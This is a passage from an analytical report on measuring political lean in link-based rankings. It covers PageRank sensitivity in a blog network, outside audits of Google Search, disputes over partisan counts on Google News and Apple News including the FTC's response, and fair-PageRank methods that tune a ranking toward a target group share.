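A link therefore has a large effect on the political balance if the linking site has a high PageRank and the link leads to a very different mix of sites than the site's other links do. An example is a link to the other side from a prominent blog that otherwise links to its own. An auditor can check by hand whether these few links are still current and whether the sites at both ends have the correct political labels, since errors in these would distort the result most.

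AURORA's theoretical guarantee does not extend to this use. Kang and colleagues proved that their step-by-step selection reaches at least 63% of the largest possible total influence. But their version of PageRank does not divide a site's score among its links, so it is more like the α-centrality that strongly favoured liberal blogs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for ordinary PageRank. In ordinary PageRank, strengthening one link weakens the site's other links, so some influences are negative. The 63% also refers to estimated influence, not the actual change in the ranking. An auditor should therefore use AURORA to find candidates and then rerun PageRank without them.

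### Computing costs

Xie and colleagues reported how long their tool took to delete every site in turn:

| Network | Sites | Links | Total time | Time per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 464 | 6,676 | 2.5 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Political blogs | 397 | 12,365 | 3 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| Facebook users | 734 | 74,254 | 25.5 minutes | 2.1 seconds |

They state that the computing time grows in proportion to n²m, where n is the number of sites and m the number of links. They therefore reduced the Reddit and blog networks, and they warn that the results for the full networks may differ.

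Reducing the blog network was hardly necessary. By their formula, deleting each of the 1,490 blogs in turn would take a little over an hour. If the time per deletion grows only with the number of links, which fits the Facebook figure better, it would take about 17 minutes. That is a long wait in an interactive tool but acceptable for a one-off audit. A full run would avoid the cut at 30 links and use a network whose liberal share is known.

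AURORA needs much less computation on very large networks, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of links times k. Kang and colleagues confirmed this on a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users and 30.6 million links. Ranking every link by its effect on a side's PageRank share takes about as much computation as running PageRank twice, once for the scores p and once for the values V.

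The blog network is small enough for an auditor to delete each blog in turn and record the liberal share of the top 100 each time, which the sensitivity index does not include. The 1,490 resulting shares would show whether a five-point fall is exceptional or whether dozens of blogs have a similar effect. These deletions would test only the loss of one blog at a time. A crawl can also miss many links at once, and testing the effect of that requires resampling the links.

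## Google Search: audits by researchers

Anyone with the 2004 blog data can rerun PageRank, or delete a blog and see how the order changes. Google publishes neither its link data nor its ranking code, so outside researchers can only enter queries and save the results. They can still test some causes, because they choose who searches, from where, when and for what. If they change one of these, keep the rest fixed and consistently get different results, they know what caused the difference. They cannot vary the links between websites or Google's other signals in this way.

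### Three ways to collect results

In one audit design, volunteers install a browser extension that saves their search results. This shows what real people get with their own logins, cookies and search history, but volunteers are few and rarely representative.

Researchers can also program browsers to type queries and scroll through the results as a person would. They can give these browsers invented accounts or start each one without a history, and run dozens at the same time from different places. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) describes a 2013 test with invented accounts. In that test, Google tailored results more for logged-in accounts and, to some extent, by location, but not by what the account had searched for or browsed before.

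The simplest design is to send the same list of queries every day from a browser with no search or browsing history. This can track results for every candidate in an election over several months, but it doesn't measure the effects of personalisation.

### 187 volunteers after Trump's inauguration

In early 2017, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson recruited 187 Americans through two websites for paid survey work. Their browser extension ran each search at the same time in a normal window and an incognito window, which does not use the person's existing cookies. It started with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump", "liberal" and "Russia", and also searched for the four suggestions Google's autocomplete offered for each, which made 105 queries per person. In total, it collected pairs of results pages for 15,337 queries.

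To compare the two pages in a pair, they used rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × A(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

A(d) is the fraction of the first d results that the two lists have in common. The parameter p sets how much the top of the list counts. They chose p = 0.938, which gives the first 13 places 80.4% of the weight, the same as those places' share of clicks. Personalisation is 1 − RBO. It is 0.062 if two lists differ only in the order of the first two results, and 0.004 if they differ only in the order of the ninth and tenth.

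Robertson, Lazer and Wilson found relatively little personalisation. Personalisation was 19.3% higher for people logged in to a Google account, and 37.6% higher on January 20 than on February 17. It did not differ significantly between Democrats, Republicans and others.

However, this measure does not account for political direction. Moving Fox News from second place to first gives the same score whether the searcher is a Republican or a Democrat. Both windows also use the same internet connection, so tailoring by location affects both and cancels out. The sample leaned left, as only 22% of the volunteers, or about 41 people, had a positive opinion of Donald Trump at a time when 42.3% of Americans approved of him.

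### Lower results leaned further left

Robertson and colleagues measured the political lean of the same volunteers' results with the audience scores described earlier, on which a lower score means a more Democratic audience. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so giving higher places more weight moved a page's average lean to the right. The size and direction of the lean varied with the query and the type of result, and the researchers found little evidence that Google shut people into a "filter bubble" of sources that agreed with them.

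The rightward shift does not settle the complaint that Google favours the left, because it only compares results with others on the same page. Suppose the first five results on a page score −0.1 and the last five −0.3, where negative scores lean left. The plain average is −0.20, but if each result gets half the attention of the one above it, the weighted average is −0.11. The order moves the average to the right, although every result leans left. An auditor would need the input bias to test the complaint, and outsiders cannot measure it for Google.

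The finding about position is more robust than any statement about the page as a whole. A researcher could reasonably set the neutral point of the scores somewhere other than 0. That would change whether a page counts as left- or right-leaning, but not whether its lower results lean further left than its upper ones. Robertson and colleagues published four other scales alongside their own, so a sceptic can rescore the domains and check whether a result holds.

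Scoring domains also misses part of what searchers see. In the volunteers' normal windows, answer boxes and news cards filled 64.8% of the first places, and 65.5% of the answer boxes had no web address to score. Domain scores also miss the short extracts under each link. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search*, scored the wording of these extracts and of the pages they came from, and found that the extracts were generally more partisan.

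### What people saw and what they chose

Everyone in the 2017 audit searched for terms the researchers had picked. Robertson and a different group of colleagues then recorded people's own searches during the 2018 and 2020 US elections, and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. They distinguished the sources that appeared in a person's results (exposure) from the sources the person then visited (engagement). They rated news domains using the 2018 audience scores and identified unreliable ones using outside lists.

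The study covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020 (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan "filter bubble"*). People's politics were weakly and inconsistently related to how partisan or unreliable their results were, and more consistently related to which results they followed. The study's browser extension also recorded the other sites they visited, and overall they engaged with more partisan content than Google had shown them (Scimex, *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*). Strong Republicans visited significantly more unreliable news than strong Democrats, but Google contributed little to this compared with other routes, such as going directly to a favourite site (Tech Policy Press, *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching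 Google*).

These results are stronger evidence against a filter bubble than the 2017 audit because people typed their own queries. Their exposure reflected both the words they chose and any use Google made of their history, yet it differed little between the two sides.

But a filter bubble is different from a lean. If Google showed everybody the same ten left-leaning newspapers, the sources shown would be unrelated to a person's politics, and the study would find no bubble. The study tests whether Google treats Democrats and Republicans differently, but not whether it treats left-leaning and right-leaning websites differently.

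### Candidates' names

For *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues searched Google for the name of every candidate for federal office, daily for about six months before the 2018 midterm elections. They collected more than 4 million URLs and scored the domains with existing measures of partisanship. According to Stanford News (2019), the scores were based on about 44,000 Twitter users, and most of the sources were centrist.

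Search results for Democratic and Republican candidates were largely similar in partisanship. The difference between incumbents and challengers was bigger, with incumbents getting more moderate and mainstream results. A likely reason is that a sitting member of Congress has official pages and years of press coverage, while an unknown challenger may have little beyond a campaign site and coverage from a few sympathetic outlets. If so, the gap would appear even if the same ranking rule applied to everyone.

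A later audit had a similar result for members of the House of Representatives. *Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20.1 million results pages from 2020 and found no significant difference in partisanship between searches for Democrats and for Republicans. Google placed pages that the politicians controlled, such as official sites and social media accounts, above news sites. Among news sites, it favoured local over national outlets and reliable over unreliable ones. The searcher's location made little difference.

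Search results can treat a Democrat and a Republican equally and still lean left overall, if the same mostly liberal outlets appear for both. For *Marginalizing the Mainstream*, researchers searched for candidates, parties and election issues between January 2019 and March 2020. Among the top 20 results per query, liberal sources outnumbered conservative ones.

All three audits depend on queries that researchers chose. Names are convenient queries because they can be used in the same way for both parties, but *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines* found, partly from a survey before the 2018 elections, that voters look for a much broader range of information than audits had covered.

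### Google and Bing before the 2024 election

For *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025), Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues used automated browsers to collect 305,901 results from Google and Bing. They ran the searches monthly from June to October 2024 and daily from October 23 to November 10, except during a three-day failure. The browsers searched from three US locations in the monthly rounds and six in the daily ones, and deleted their cookies after every query. Some queries were neutral, such as "elections united states", and others named a candidate.

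The researchers used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to classify news outlets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, and left other kinds of site unrated. About half of the news results came from left-leaning outlets, and between 15% and 35% came from right-leaning ones. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten that appeared most often.

The query clearly affected which outlets appeared in the results. The table gives odds ratios for a news result coming from a right-leaning outlet when the query named a Republican, compared with a neutral query. The first column counts all results, including those from unrated sites.

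| Source | Results collected | Odds ratio, monthly | Odds ratio, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | 86,372 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Google, news block | 115,313 | 3.13 | 2.79 |
| Bing | 104,216 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

An odds ratio of 3.13 would raise a share of 15% to about 36%. Queries about Democrats had weaker effects. In the monthly data, they made left-leaning outlets more likely to appear in the ordinary results of both search engines, but not in Google's news block.

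Search location changed these gaps by only a few percentage points. The date mattered more in the news block, the set of recent stories above the ordinary results. On November 3, left-leaning outlets' share was 13.5 points higher for queries about Democrats than for queries about Republicans. The next day, their share was 17.8 points lower for queries about Democrats than for queries about Republicans. An auditor who collected the news block on only one of those days could have reported either pattern, depending on the day.

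The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 305,901 results come from twelve queries. Twenty browsers that search for "donald trump" at the same moment get much the same page, so one newspaper's place on that page enters the data many times. The statistical models allow for differences between browsers but not for chance differences between queries. Their very small p-values therefore apply to these twelve queries and are weak evidence about the thousands of others that voters typed.

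### The same election with the opposite lean

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues audited Google before the same election and found that it favoured Republican topics. Their automated browsers searched from 15 US counties through home internet connections and collected 2,903 first pages of results from four search engines. For queries such as "most important issues US elections 2024", they identified the issues in each headline and web address, without rating the outlets, and used voter surveys to determine which party's voters cared more about each issue.

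On Google, 83% of the classified results were about issues that mattered more to Republicans. Leaving out the economy, which most voters cared about, lowered this to 62%. Results from the other three search engines were much more balanced and leaned slightly towards Democratic issues.

Both audits can be correct. An article about immigration in a left-leaning newspaper counts for the left when the auditor rates outlets and for the right when the auditor rates issues. Neither method detects whether the article supports or attacks a party. Someone who wants to claim that Google helped one side in 2024 can find a careful audit to support the claim for either side, so the claim means little unless they also say what the audit counted.

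Damião and colleagues found a larger imbalance before the European Parliament election of June 2024. In the five countries they studied, Google's results mentioned the radical right far more often than outside benchmarks would predict. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in polls, 32 above its 2019 result and 17 above its share of media coverage. The last comparison is the most useful for finding the cause because it suggests that press coverage explains only part of the excess. The study did not measure tone, so many of the remaining mentions could be critical.

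### Reading the pages: immigration in Sweden

In *Is Google Liberal on Immigration?*, Olsson, Madison and Ekström measured the tone of pages found through Google. On a single day in November 2020, they searched for eight terms from eight municipalities in southern Sweden, some governed by parties friendly to immigration and others by its opponents, and kept the top 30 links from each search. Five university students read every page and rated its attitude to immigration as negative, neutral or positive, according to *Does Google Search favor a liberal view on immigration?* (Petrova, 2026). News coverage of the study appeared in August 2026.

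Searches from the eight municipalities returned 1,920 results in total, made up of 264 different pages. If every municipality had received the same results, there would have been at most 240 different pages, so location made almost no difference.

On average the pages were positive about immigration, but this varied by search term. "Diversity" and "integration" returned very positive pages, "Islam" returned neutral ones such as school study guides, and "crime and ethnicity" returned a mixed and more politicised set. The first few links were almost always neutral, often government sites or encyclopedias, and the positive pages came lower down. As in the American data from 2017, the ranking therefore reduced a lean already present in the results.

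The students rated pages by what they said, whereas audience scores depend on who shared them. But five students are a small and unrepresentative panel. Olsson and colleagues also measured the lean relative to a neutral midpoint rather than to what Swedish websites in general say about immigration. If most Swedish pages about "diversity" are positive, a random sample of them would have leaned the same way.

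### AI-written answers

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, and chatbots with web access also cite sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) covers more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. About 9% of the citations were to news sites. The news citations went mostly to a few outlets, leaned liberal and rarely included low-credibility sources, much like the news results in earlier audits of ordinary search. The political lean was measured only for that 9%, and the prompts came from people trying out AI systems on a comparison website, whose questions may differ from those voters ask.

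The resemblance may arise partly because these systems usually combine a language model with a conventional search engine. Before the US election, Damião and colleagues found that Microsoft's Copilot, which had web access, covered almost the same mix of issues as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their US sample included only 77 chatbot answers, from Copilot and ChatGPT together.

Audits of cited sources also need a new way to measure attention. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center report, which found that people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. A newspaper that supplies a summary's main point may influence many readers who never visit its site, while the tenth source listed may influence nobody.

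### What outsiders cannot separate

A political lean in Google's results could come from the query, the available pages, the links between them or Google's other signals. Researchers can vary the query to test its effect, which was large in both the 2024 audit and the Swedish study. They have also tested location and personal history, which mattered much less.

Researchers auditing Google Search can neither change nor list the pages available for it to rank. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that Google may have lowered the position of some right-leaning outlets after controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election. Another possibility is that left-leaning outlets published more about the election, which would produce the same share of results for each side. Damião and colleagues also note that pages may rank high because many people visit them, while people also visit pages because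 they rank high.

Google says little about how much links count and has not published any weights. Its documents and the antitrust evidence described earlier confirm that PageRank is still one of many ranking signals. Google tells website owners that it uses links as a signal of relevance and to discover new pages. In September 2023, Gary Illyes of Google's search team told a conference that people overestimated links, which had not been among the top three signals for some time. Stening reports that Google told CNBC it keeps some ranking factors secret so that people cannot game the system.

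Comparing search engines would not establish whether links cause the lean towards left-leaning outlets. Makhortykh and colleagues repeat an assumption from the marketing company Semrush that Google gives more weight to the range of sites that link to a page, and Bing to readability and freshness. If that is true and links cause the lean, Google should show more of it than Bing. But the two companies also differ in their indexes, click data and spam rules, which could produce such a gap even if links had no effect, or hide a gap that links caused.

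A researcher could also count the links to each outlet in a public crawl of the web, such as the non-profit Common Crawl's, and check whether well-linked outlets rank higher. They probably do, but that would not show that links are the cause. A national newspaper has more links than a partisan blog, but it also has more clicks, more reporters and fresher stories, so it might stay on top even if Google removed links from its formula. Only someone with access to the ranking system could run it with and without links on the same queries, much as others have compared algorithms on the 2004 blogs. Even then, a small change in the rankings would show only that the other signals favour the same sites, some of which may have won their readers through years of high rankings based on links.

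## Google News: disputes over the right baseline

The front page of Google News shows headlines without a query, so search terms, which mattered a lot in the audits of Google Search, cannot explain its political balance. That balance became an issue in US politics in 2026, after two organisations counted the stories from outlets on each side and found almost none from the right. Whether this indicates a biased ranking depends on what share should have come from the right, which few people in the dispute have specified.

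### The AllSides count

AllSides is a US company that rates the political lean of news outlets. Weinzierl and Mastrine (2025), in *Google News Bias Analysis, 2025*, describe how it sampled Google News from November 17 to 30, 2025. Between 10 and 11 a.m. Eastern time each day, AllSides recorded the articles in three sections of the homepage, "Top Stories", "U.S." and "World". This produced 218 articles from 32 outlets. The report lists every article, which makes a recount possible:

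| AllSides rating of the outlet | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 26 | 12% |
| Lean Left | 134 | 61% |
| Center | 54 | 25% |
| Lean Right | 0 | 0% |
| Right | 2 | 1% |
| Not rated | 2 | 1% |

Both articles from the right came from Fox News. Five outlets (the New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and the Washington Post) supplied 111 of the 218 articles, so the result depends heavily on how AllSides rates a few large newsrooms.

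The ratings come mainly from surveys in which Americans judge articles without knowing the source, and from reviews by a panel with members from across the political spectrum. Each rating applies to a whole outlet, so a Chicago Sun-Times report on the city's snowiest November day counts as left, while ABC 7 Chicago's report on the same snowfall counts as centre.

In 2018 the conservative site PJ Media claimed that 96% of Google News results for "Trump" came from left-leaning outlets. PolitiFact objected that the chart behind this figure put every outlet that was not openly conservative on the left, including Reuters and the Associated Press. AllSides labels outlets more carefully, and its count would still favour the left if all 134 Lean Left articles were moved to the centre. The left would then have 26 articles to the right's two, a ratio of 13 to 1 instead of 80 to 1.

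AllSides also reported that the left's share rose from 61% in 2022 to 63%, 66% and then 73% in 2025, while the right's went from 3% to 6%, 5% and 1%. AllSides' *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026) warns that changes in its ratings affect the comparison. The two changes it names, which moved the Guardian and the Associated Press from Lean Left to Left, do not affect the combined left share. New ratings for previously unrated outlets could have a larger effect. The drop in the right's share from 5% to 1% also represents only about nine articles in a sample of this size.

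### The Media Research Center counts

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative campaign group, publishes monthly counts on its website NewsBusters. Its researchers record the top 20 stories on Google News each morning and look up each outlet's AllSides rating. The figures below come from NewsBusters' *Google News in December* (2026) and *314-11* (2026).

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
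|---|---|---|
| Stories recorded | 600 | 560 |
| Stories from rated outlets | 522 | 487 |
| Left | 367 (70.3%) | 314 (64.5%) |
| Centre | 148 (28.4%) | 162 (33.3%) |
| Right | 7 (1.3%) | 11 (2.3%) |

Unlike AllSides, the MRC leaves unrated outlets out of its percentages. Its December release gives the left's 70.3% as a share of all stories, but that figure is a share of stories from rated outlets. Of all 600 stories, 61% came from outlets on the left and 1.2% from outlets on the right.

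The MRC does not say which sections its 20 stories came from. About 13% of them were from unrated outlets, compared with 1% in the AllSides sample, and the February stories included some from Variety and HuffPost Life, so the MRC probably sampled beyond the three news sections.

The MRC and AllSides use the same ratings, so the MRC's counts cannot confirm that the ratings are right, but they do show that the two weeks AllSides chose were not unusual. *Election Interference?* (Moon, 2026) covers Google News, Apple News, MSN and Yahoo News together over a longer period, from November 2025 to early September 2026. Of 21,096 rated articles, 68% came from the left and 5% from the right.

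The MRC also complains that Google News "buried" the lone right-leaning article below other stories on 45% of the days when there was one. This complaint is weaker, because if "buried" means in the lower half of the 20 places, an article placed at random would land there 50% of the time.

### Algorithms or editors

Weinzierl and Mastrine describe the three sections as unaffected by algorithms, and The Dallas Express called them "human-curated". But Google says that algorithms choose and order the stories on Google News, and that no human editors pick them. AllSides seems to have confused automated ranking with personalisation, which these sections lack.

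The counts therefore describe the output of a ranking system based partly on links. Google says it can use links from other prominent websites on the subject as one signal for ranking news.

Apple News works differently from Google News. In-house editors choose some of its stories and an algorithm chooses the rest, according to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*. A lopsided count of left- and right-leaning outlets on Apple News could therefore reflect the editors' choices, which studying a ranking formula would not reveal.

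### The government's response

The strongest official reaction concerned Apple News rather than Google News. The MRC had counted 620 stories from rated outlets on Apple News in January 2026, of which 440 came from the left, 180 from the centre and none from the right. In February Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. His letter cites the MRC's reports, according to MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Apple Over News Curation*.

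The FTC gave three grounds on which favouring one political side could break the law:

- it contradicts the service's own terms;
- it goes against what consumers reasonably expect, and the company does not disclose it;
- it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

Ferguson wrote that the FTC is not the "speech police" but can act against misrepresentation, according to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police,’* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) reports that he asked Cook to review whether Apple News matched its terms and, if not, to "take corrective action swiftly". The first two grounds concern deception, so a company that openly advertised a left-leaning feed would face little risk under them. MediaPost reports that the FTC was facing two lawsuits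 that accused it of violating the First Amendment.

NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) reports that after the letter became public, the MRC counted eight articles (2%) from right-leaning outlets on Apple News during the rest of February.

The White House accused Google, MSN and Apple News of amplifying only left-wing news. It attributed all 620 of the January stories to left-leaning organisations, although the MRC had put 180 of them in the centre. It also said aggregators should feature all kinds of news "proportionately", but did not specify in proportion to what.

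### Google's replies

In April 2026, after the White House press secretary had publicised the AllSides results, a Google spokesperson dismissed them as based on "arbitrary ratings and a tiny two-week snapshot". The Dallas Express reports that Google also accused the study of overlooking personalisation. However, Google states on its own pages that headlines in Google News are not personalised to individuals, though they vary with language and region. Four yearly samples and the MRC's monthly counts also partly address the complaint about the two-week snapshot.

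Personalisation is a better objection to the MRC. In the summer the group accused Google of hiding critical stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. According to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, Google replied that the MRC had used a single account and checked only once a day, although the feed changes all day. Dan Schneider of the MRC compared the method to a blood test, which doctors also take only now and then. He said checks at other times of day had made no meaningful difference.

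That answers the point about timing but not the one about using a single account in a fixed place. The MRC could settle the second point by repeating the count from new accounts in several states. But personalisation is unlikely to be the main explanation, because AllSides found much the same balance in sections that aren't personalised.

### One list, five verdicts

Even a perfect count would not settle the dispute, because the verdict on the same list can reverse with the baseline.

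In a hypothetical country, 60 news outlets lean left and 40 lean right. Each left-leaning outlet publishes 16 articles a day, and each right-leaning outlet publishes six. The right-leaning outlets get 30% of all visits. A rating firm judges 50 outlets reliable, five of them right-leaning. A news site shows 20 stories, five of them (25%) from right-leaning outlets.

| Baseline | Right's share of baseline | Right's representation ratio |
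|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.50 |
| Outlets in existence | 40% | 0.63 |
| Readership | 30% | 0.83 |
| Articles published | 20% | 1.25 |
| Reliable outlets | 10% | 2.50 |

Depending on the baseline, the right's share of the same page is either half or two and a half times its fair share. The last row also depends on the rating firm's judgments. If the firm wrongly failed ten reliable right-leaning outlets, the correct baseline would be 15 out of 60, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to exactly 1.

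### Equal shares and the supply of news

AllSides uses close to equal shares in its own news feed, drawing 36% of its sources from the left, 30% from the centre and 34% from the right in the first half of 2025. By that standard, the right's 1% on Google News is about a thirtieth of what it should be. The argument for equal shares is that readers see every point of view, regardless of how many outlets hold it. But the rule does not account for how much news each side produces or how good it is, and the target share changes with the number of categories. AllSides does not claim that Google should adopt equal shares. Weinzierl and Mastrine call their analysis descriptive and say that what Google News should show is a question for ethics.

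Counting all existing outlets has the same weakness as counting sites in a blog network, and nobody has that count for news outlets. Google says people saw content from over 145,000 sources on Google News in one month. AllSides has rated about 2,400 outlets, less than 2% of that number.

A count of articles at least reflects what an aggregator has to choose from. AllSides' chief executive, John Gable, similarly explained the left tilt in the company's 2018 findings by saying that most online news, and most reading of it, is "from a left perspective" (quoted in Media Bias/Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds*, 2018).

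The supply of articles affects which stories Google News shows, as well as which outlets. Google says it identifies top stories mainly from what publishers are writing about, then selects articles on each one. If most large newsrooms lean left and ignore a scandal that embarrasses Democrats, the scandal may never become a top story, even if the ranking treats all outlets alike. The MRC complained that only four of the 840 Google News stories it checked over six weeks were about a fraud scandal in Minnesota. Determining whether the ranking or the newsrooms caused this would require knowing how many articles all publishers had written about the scandal.

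### Readership

The critics' best argument is the MRC's comparison of the outlets that Google and its competitors promote with the outlets that people visit most. NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026) uses the trade magazine Press Gazette's list of the 50 most-visited news websites in the US in April 2026. After the MRC removed aggregators and unrated sites, 25 left-leaning, eight centre and six right-leaning outlets remained. It found that the 50 sources promoted most by the four news apps included 23 of the left-leaning outlets, six of the centre outlets and one of the right-leaning outlets, Fox News. The New York Post, the Daily Mail, Breitbart, the Gateway Pundit and Newsmax were missing.

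The same list can serve as a baseline for the MRC's February count of Google News:

| Side | Share of most-visited sites | Share of rated stories | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| Centre | 21% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Right | 15% | 2% | 0.15 |

On this baseline, the left has almost exactly its share. The right has only about one-seventh of its share, with the rest going to centre outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. These figures support the complaint that Google News leaves out popular right-leaning outlets, but not the complaint that it inflates the left. In December, the left had 1.1 times its share and the right had 0.09 times its share.

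The baseline is rough because it counts popular sites rather than visits to them. The MRC mentions 414 million visits in April, but it gives that figure both for all six right-leaning outlets and for the five other than Fox News, so the figure cannot replace the site count as a baseline.

The MRC also argues that the aggregators send readers to left-leaning outlets, which helps keep those outlets on the list. NewsBusters' *Coincidence?* points out that traffic to Al Jazeera, Newsweek and the Minnesota Star Tribune rose or fell with how much the aggregators promoted them. A big news event could affect both traffic and promotion, so the correlation proves little by itself. But if the argument is right, demand for right-leaning outlets is higher than their current readership, and the shortfall is larger than the table shows.

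Apple has defended itself by saying that its trending sections draw on readership data. The strength of this defence depends on how Apple collects the data. If it measures reading inside its own app, outlets that it seldom shows will look unpopular.

### Public opinion

Another possible baseline is the political make-up of the public, on the reasoning that a service used by everyone should reflect everyone. This assumes that conservatives want news from conservative outlets, although many also read local papers and watch network television. An alternative is to weight outlets by how many people trust them. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans about 30 major news sources and found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to use and trust many of them, including ABC, CNN, NPR and the New York Times.

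Average trust scores can favour one side's outlets even when the poll is accurate. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans trust one outlet, while 10% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trust another. If the parties are equal in size, the first outlet averages 40% and the second 30%. A ranking by average trust then puts the first outlet above the second for everyone, including the Republicans who prefer the second.

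### The Economist's test of reliability

Google says its algorithms favour expert and authoritative sources and do not use political leanings. This defence implies a baseline in which each outlet's share depends on its quality as well as its size. The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, published in June 2019, tests that idea on the news tab of Google Search.

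The magazine searched for 31 terms for each day in 2018, using a browser with no history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and collected 175,000 links. It then built a statistical model to predict each site's share of the links for each term. The model used an outlet's popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, its accuracy ratings from fact-checking sites, its Pulitzer prizes and the results of a YouGov poll on trust in 37 sources. If Google favoured the left, left-leaning sites would appear more often than predicted and right-leaning ones less often.

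The Economist found no such pattern. Centre-left sites got the most links, but only about as many as the model predicted. Fox News got more than predicted. Most far-right sites had poor trust scores and few links, as did Daily Kos on the far left. A simple count of links would have shown a large lead for the left, which the model accounts for by audience, output and reputation.

The magazine acknowledges the main objection, that the model will be partisan if fact-checkers and Pulitzer judges are. If raters mark conservative outlets down for their politics and Google does the same, the model will correctly predict few links for those outlets, and the test will show no bias. The result is therefore evidence against bias beyond that in the quality measures, but not against bias that Google shares with them.

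*Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (Moon, 2026) compares the outlets in Google News's daily top 20 with reliability scores from the rating firms Ad Fontes and NewsGuard. Moon calls both firms leftist and treats a match between their scores and the outlets featured as further evidence of bias. The same match would also be expected if the firms were fair and Google rewarded reliability. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to check the scores independently, for example by having Democrats and Republicans look for factual errors in articles without knowing who published them.

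Some evidence suggests that right-leaning outlets can do much better in Google Search than in Google News under the same AllSides ratings. In August 2024, AllSides sampled 545 articles from searches such as "Trump News" and "Crime News". AllSides' *Google Search* reports that 68% came from the left and about 20% from the right, though its published percentages add up to 104%. Fox News was among the ten outlets that appeared most often. If the ratings were unfair to the right, they would distort both counts, so unfair ratings cannot easily explain why the right had about a fifth of the articles in Google Search and 1% of the headlines in Google News a year later. The difference could come from the search terms, the year or the way Google picks headlines.

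The Economist's exceptions suggest one way the search terms could matter. The New York Times got more links than predicted for "Trump", and Fox News got far more than predicted for "crime". The magazine concluded that Google mainly favours viral articles, which come from the left on some subjects and from the right on others. If so, the mix of subjects on a front page would affect the balance of outlets. Stories about Trump filled much of the AllSides sample, and both of its Fox News articles were about the shooting of two National Guard members in Washington.

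## Altered PageRank: ranking to a target share

If a link-based ranking departs from an agreed baseline, whoever controls the ranking can alter it until a group reaches a chosen share. Computer scientists have tried several ways of doing this with PageRank on public networks, including the 2004 blogs.

Most of this work starts from a definition by Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues. A version of PageRank is φ-fair if a group's share of PageRank equals φ, a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. φ can be the group's share of the network or its share on any other baseline.

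### Changing where the reader restarts

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues first leave the links alone and change only how likely the imaginary reader is to restart at each site. Let s(i) be the left's PageRank share for a reader who always restarts at site i, and v(i) the new probability of restarting there. Then

left's PageRank share = Σ v(i) × s(i)

This is a weighted average, so it can equal φ only if φ is between the smallest and largest values of s(i), inclusive. In the four-site network from the first section, s is 33% for A, 38% for B, 21% for C and 25% for D. Equal weights give the ordinary share of 29%. The left has half the sites, but no choice of restarts can raise its share above 38%, because even a reader who always restarts at B soon follows links to the right.

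A target of 35% can be reached, for example, by sending three quarters of the restarts to B and a twelfth to each of the other sites. B then overtakes A, even though no site links to B. The two right-leaning sites keep the top two places.

When many solutions exist, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues choose the one with the smallest utility loss, the sum of the squared differences between the new and old scores. The loss depends on whether the network contains sites with extreme values of s. In a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers, 17% of them women, the loss stayed close to the theoretical minimum for targets up to 30% but rose sharply from 40%, because very few authors had an s above 0.4. In the network of political books, where most readers in the model see mainly one side, the loss was almost at the minimum, so a divided political network is an easy case for this method.

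The exact calculation becomes slow in large networks. Kumar, Dixit and Saxena (2026), in *Fairness-Sensitive PageRank Approximation*, replace it with a formula that needs only each site's side and number of incoming links. They give each side a fixed share φ of the restarts and divide it among the side's sites in proportion to their incoming links. Adding up their formula over a side gives

PageRank share ≈ γ × φ + (1 − γ) × share of incoming links

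With a target of φ = 48% and a side that has 42.4% of the links, the side's resulting share is 43.2%, well short of the target. The shortcut is fast, but an auditor should check the resulting share before calling the ranking fair.

### Making every site pass on its score fairly

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues' other approach changes how each site passes on its score. Every site must send a fraction φ of its score to sites on the left and the rest to sites on the right, and restarts must follow the same ratio. Wherever the reader is, the next site is on the left with probability φ, so the left's PageRank share is also φ. This "locally fair" approach can reach any target, unlike changing the restarts alone.

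They illustrate the neighbourhood version with a site that has one link to the first group and four to the second, with φ = 0.5. Ordinary PageRank gives each of the five linked sites a fifth of the score the site passes on. The neighbourhood version gives half to the single linked site in the first group and an eighth to each of the four in the second.

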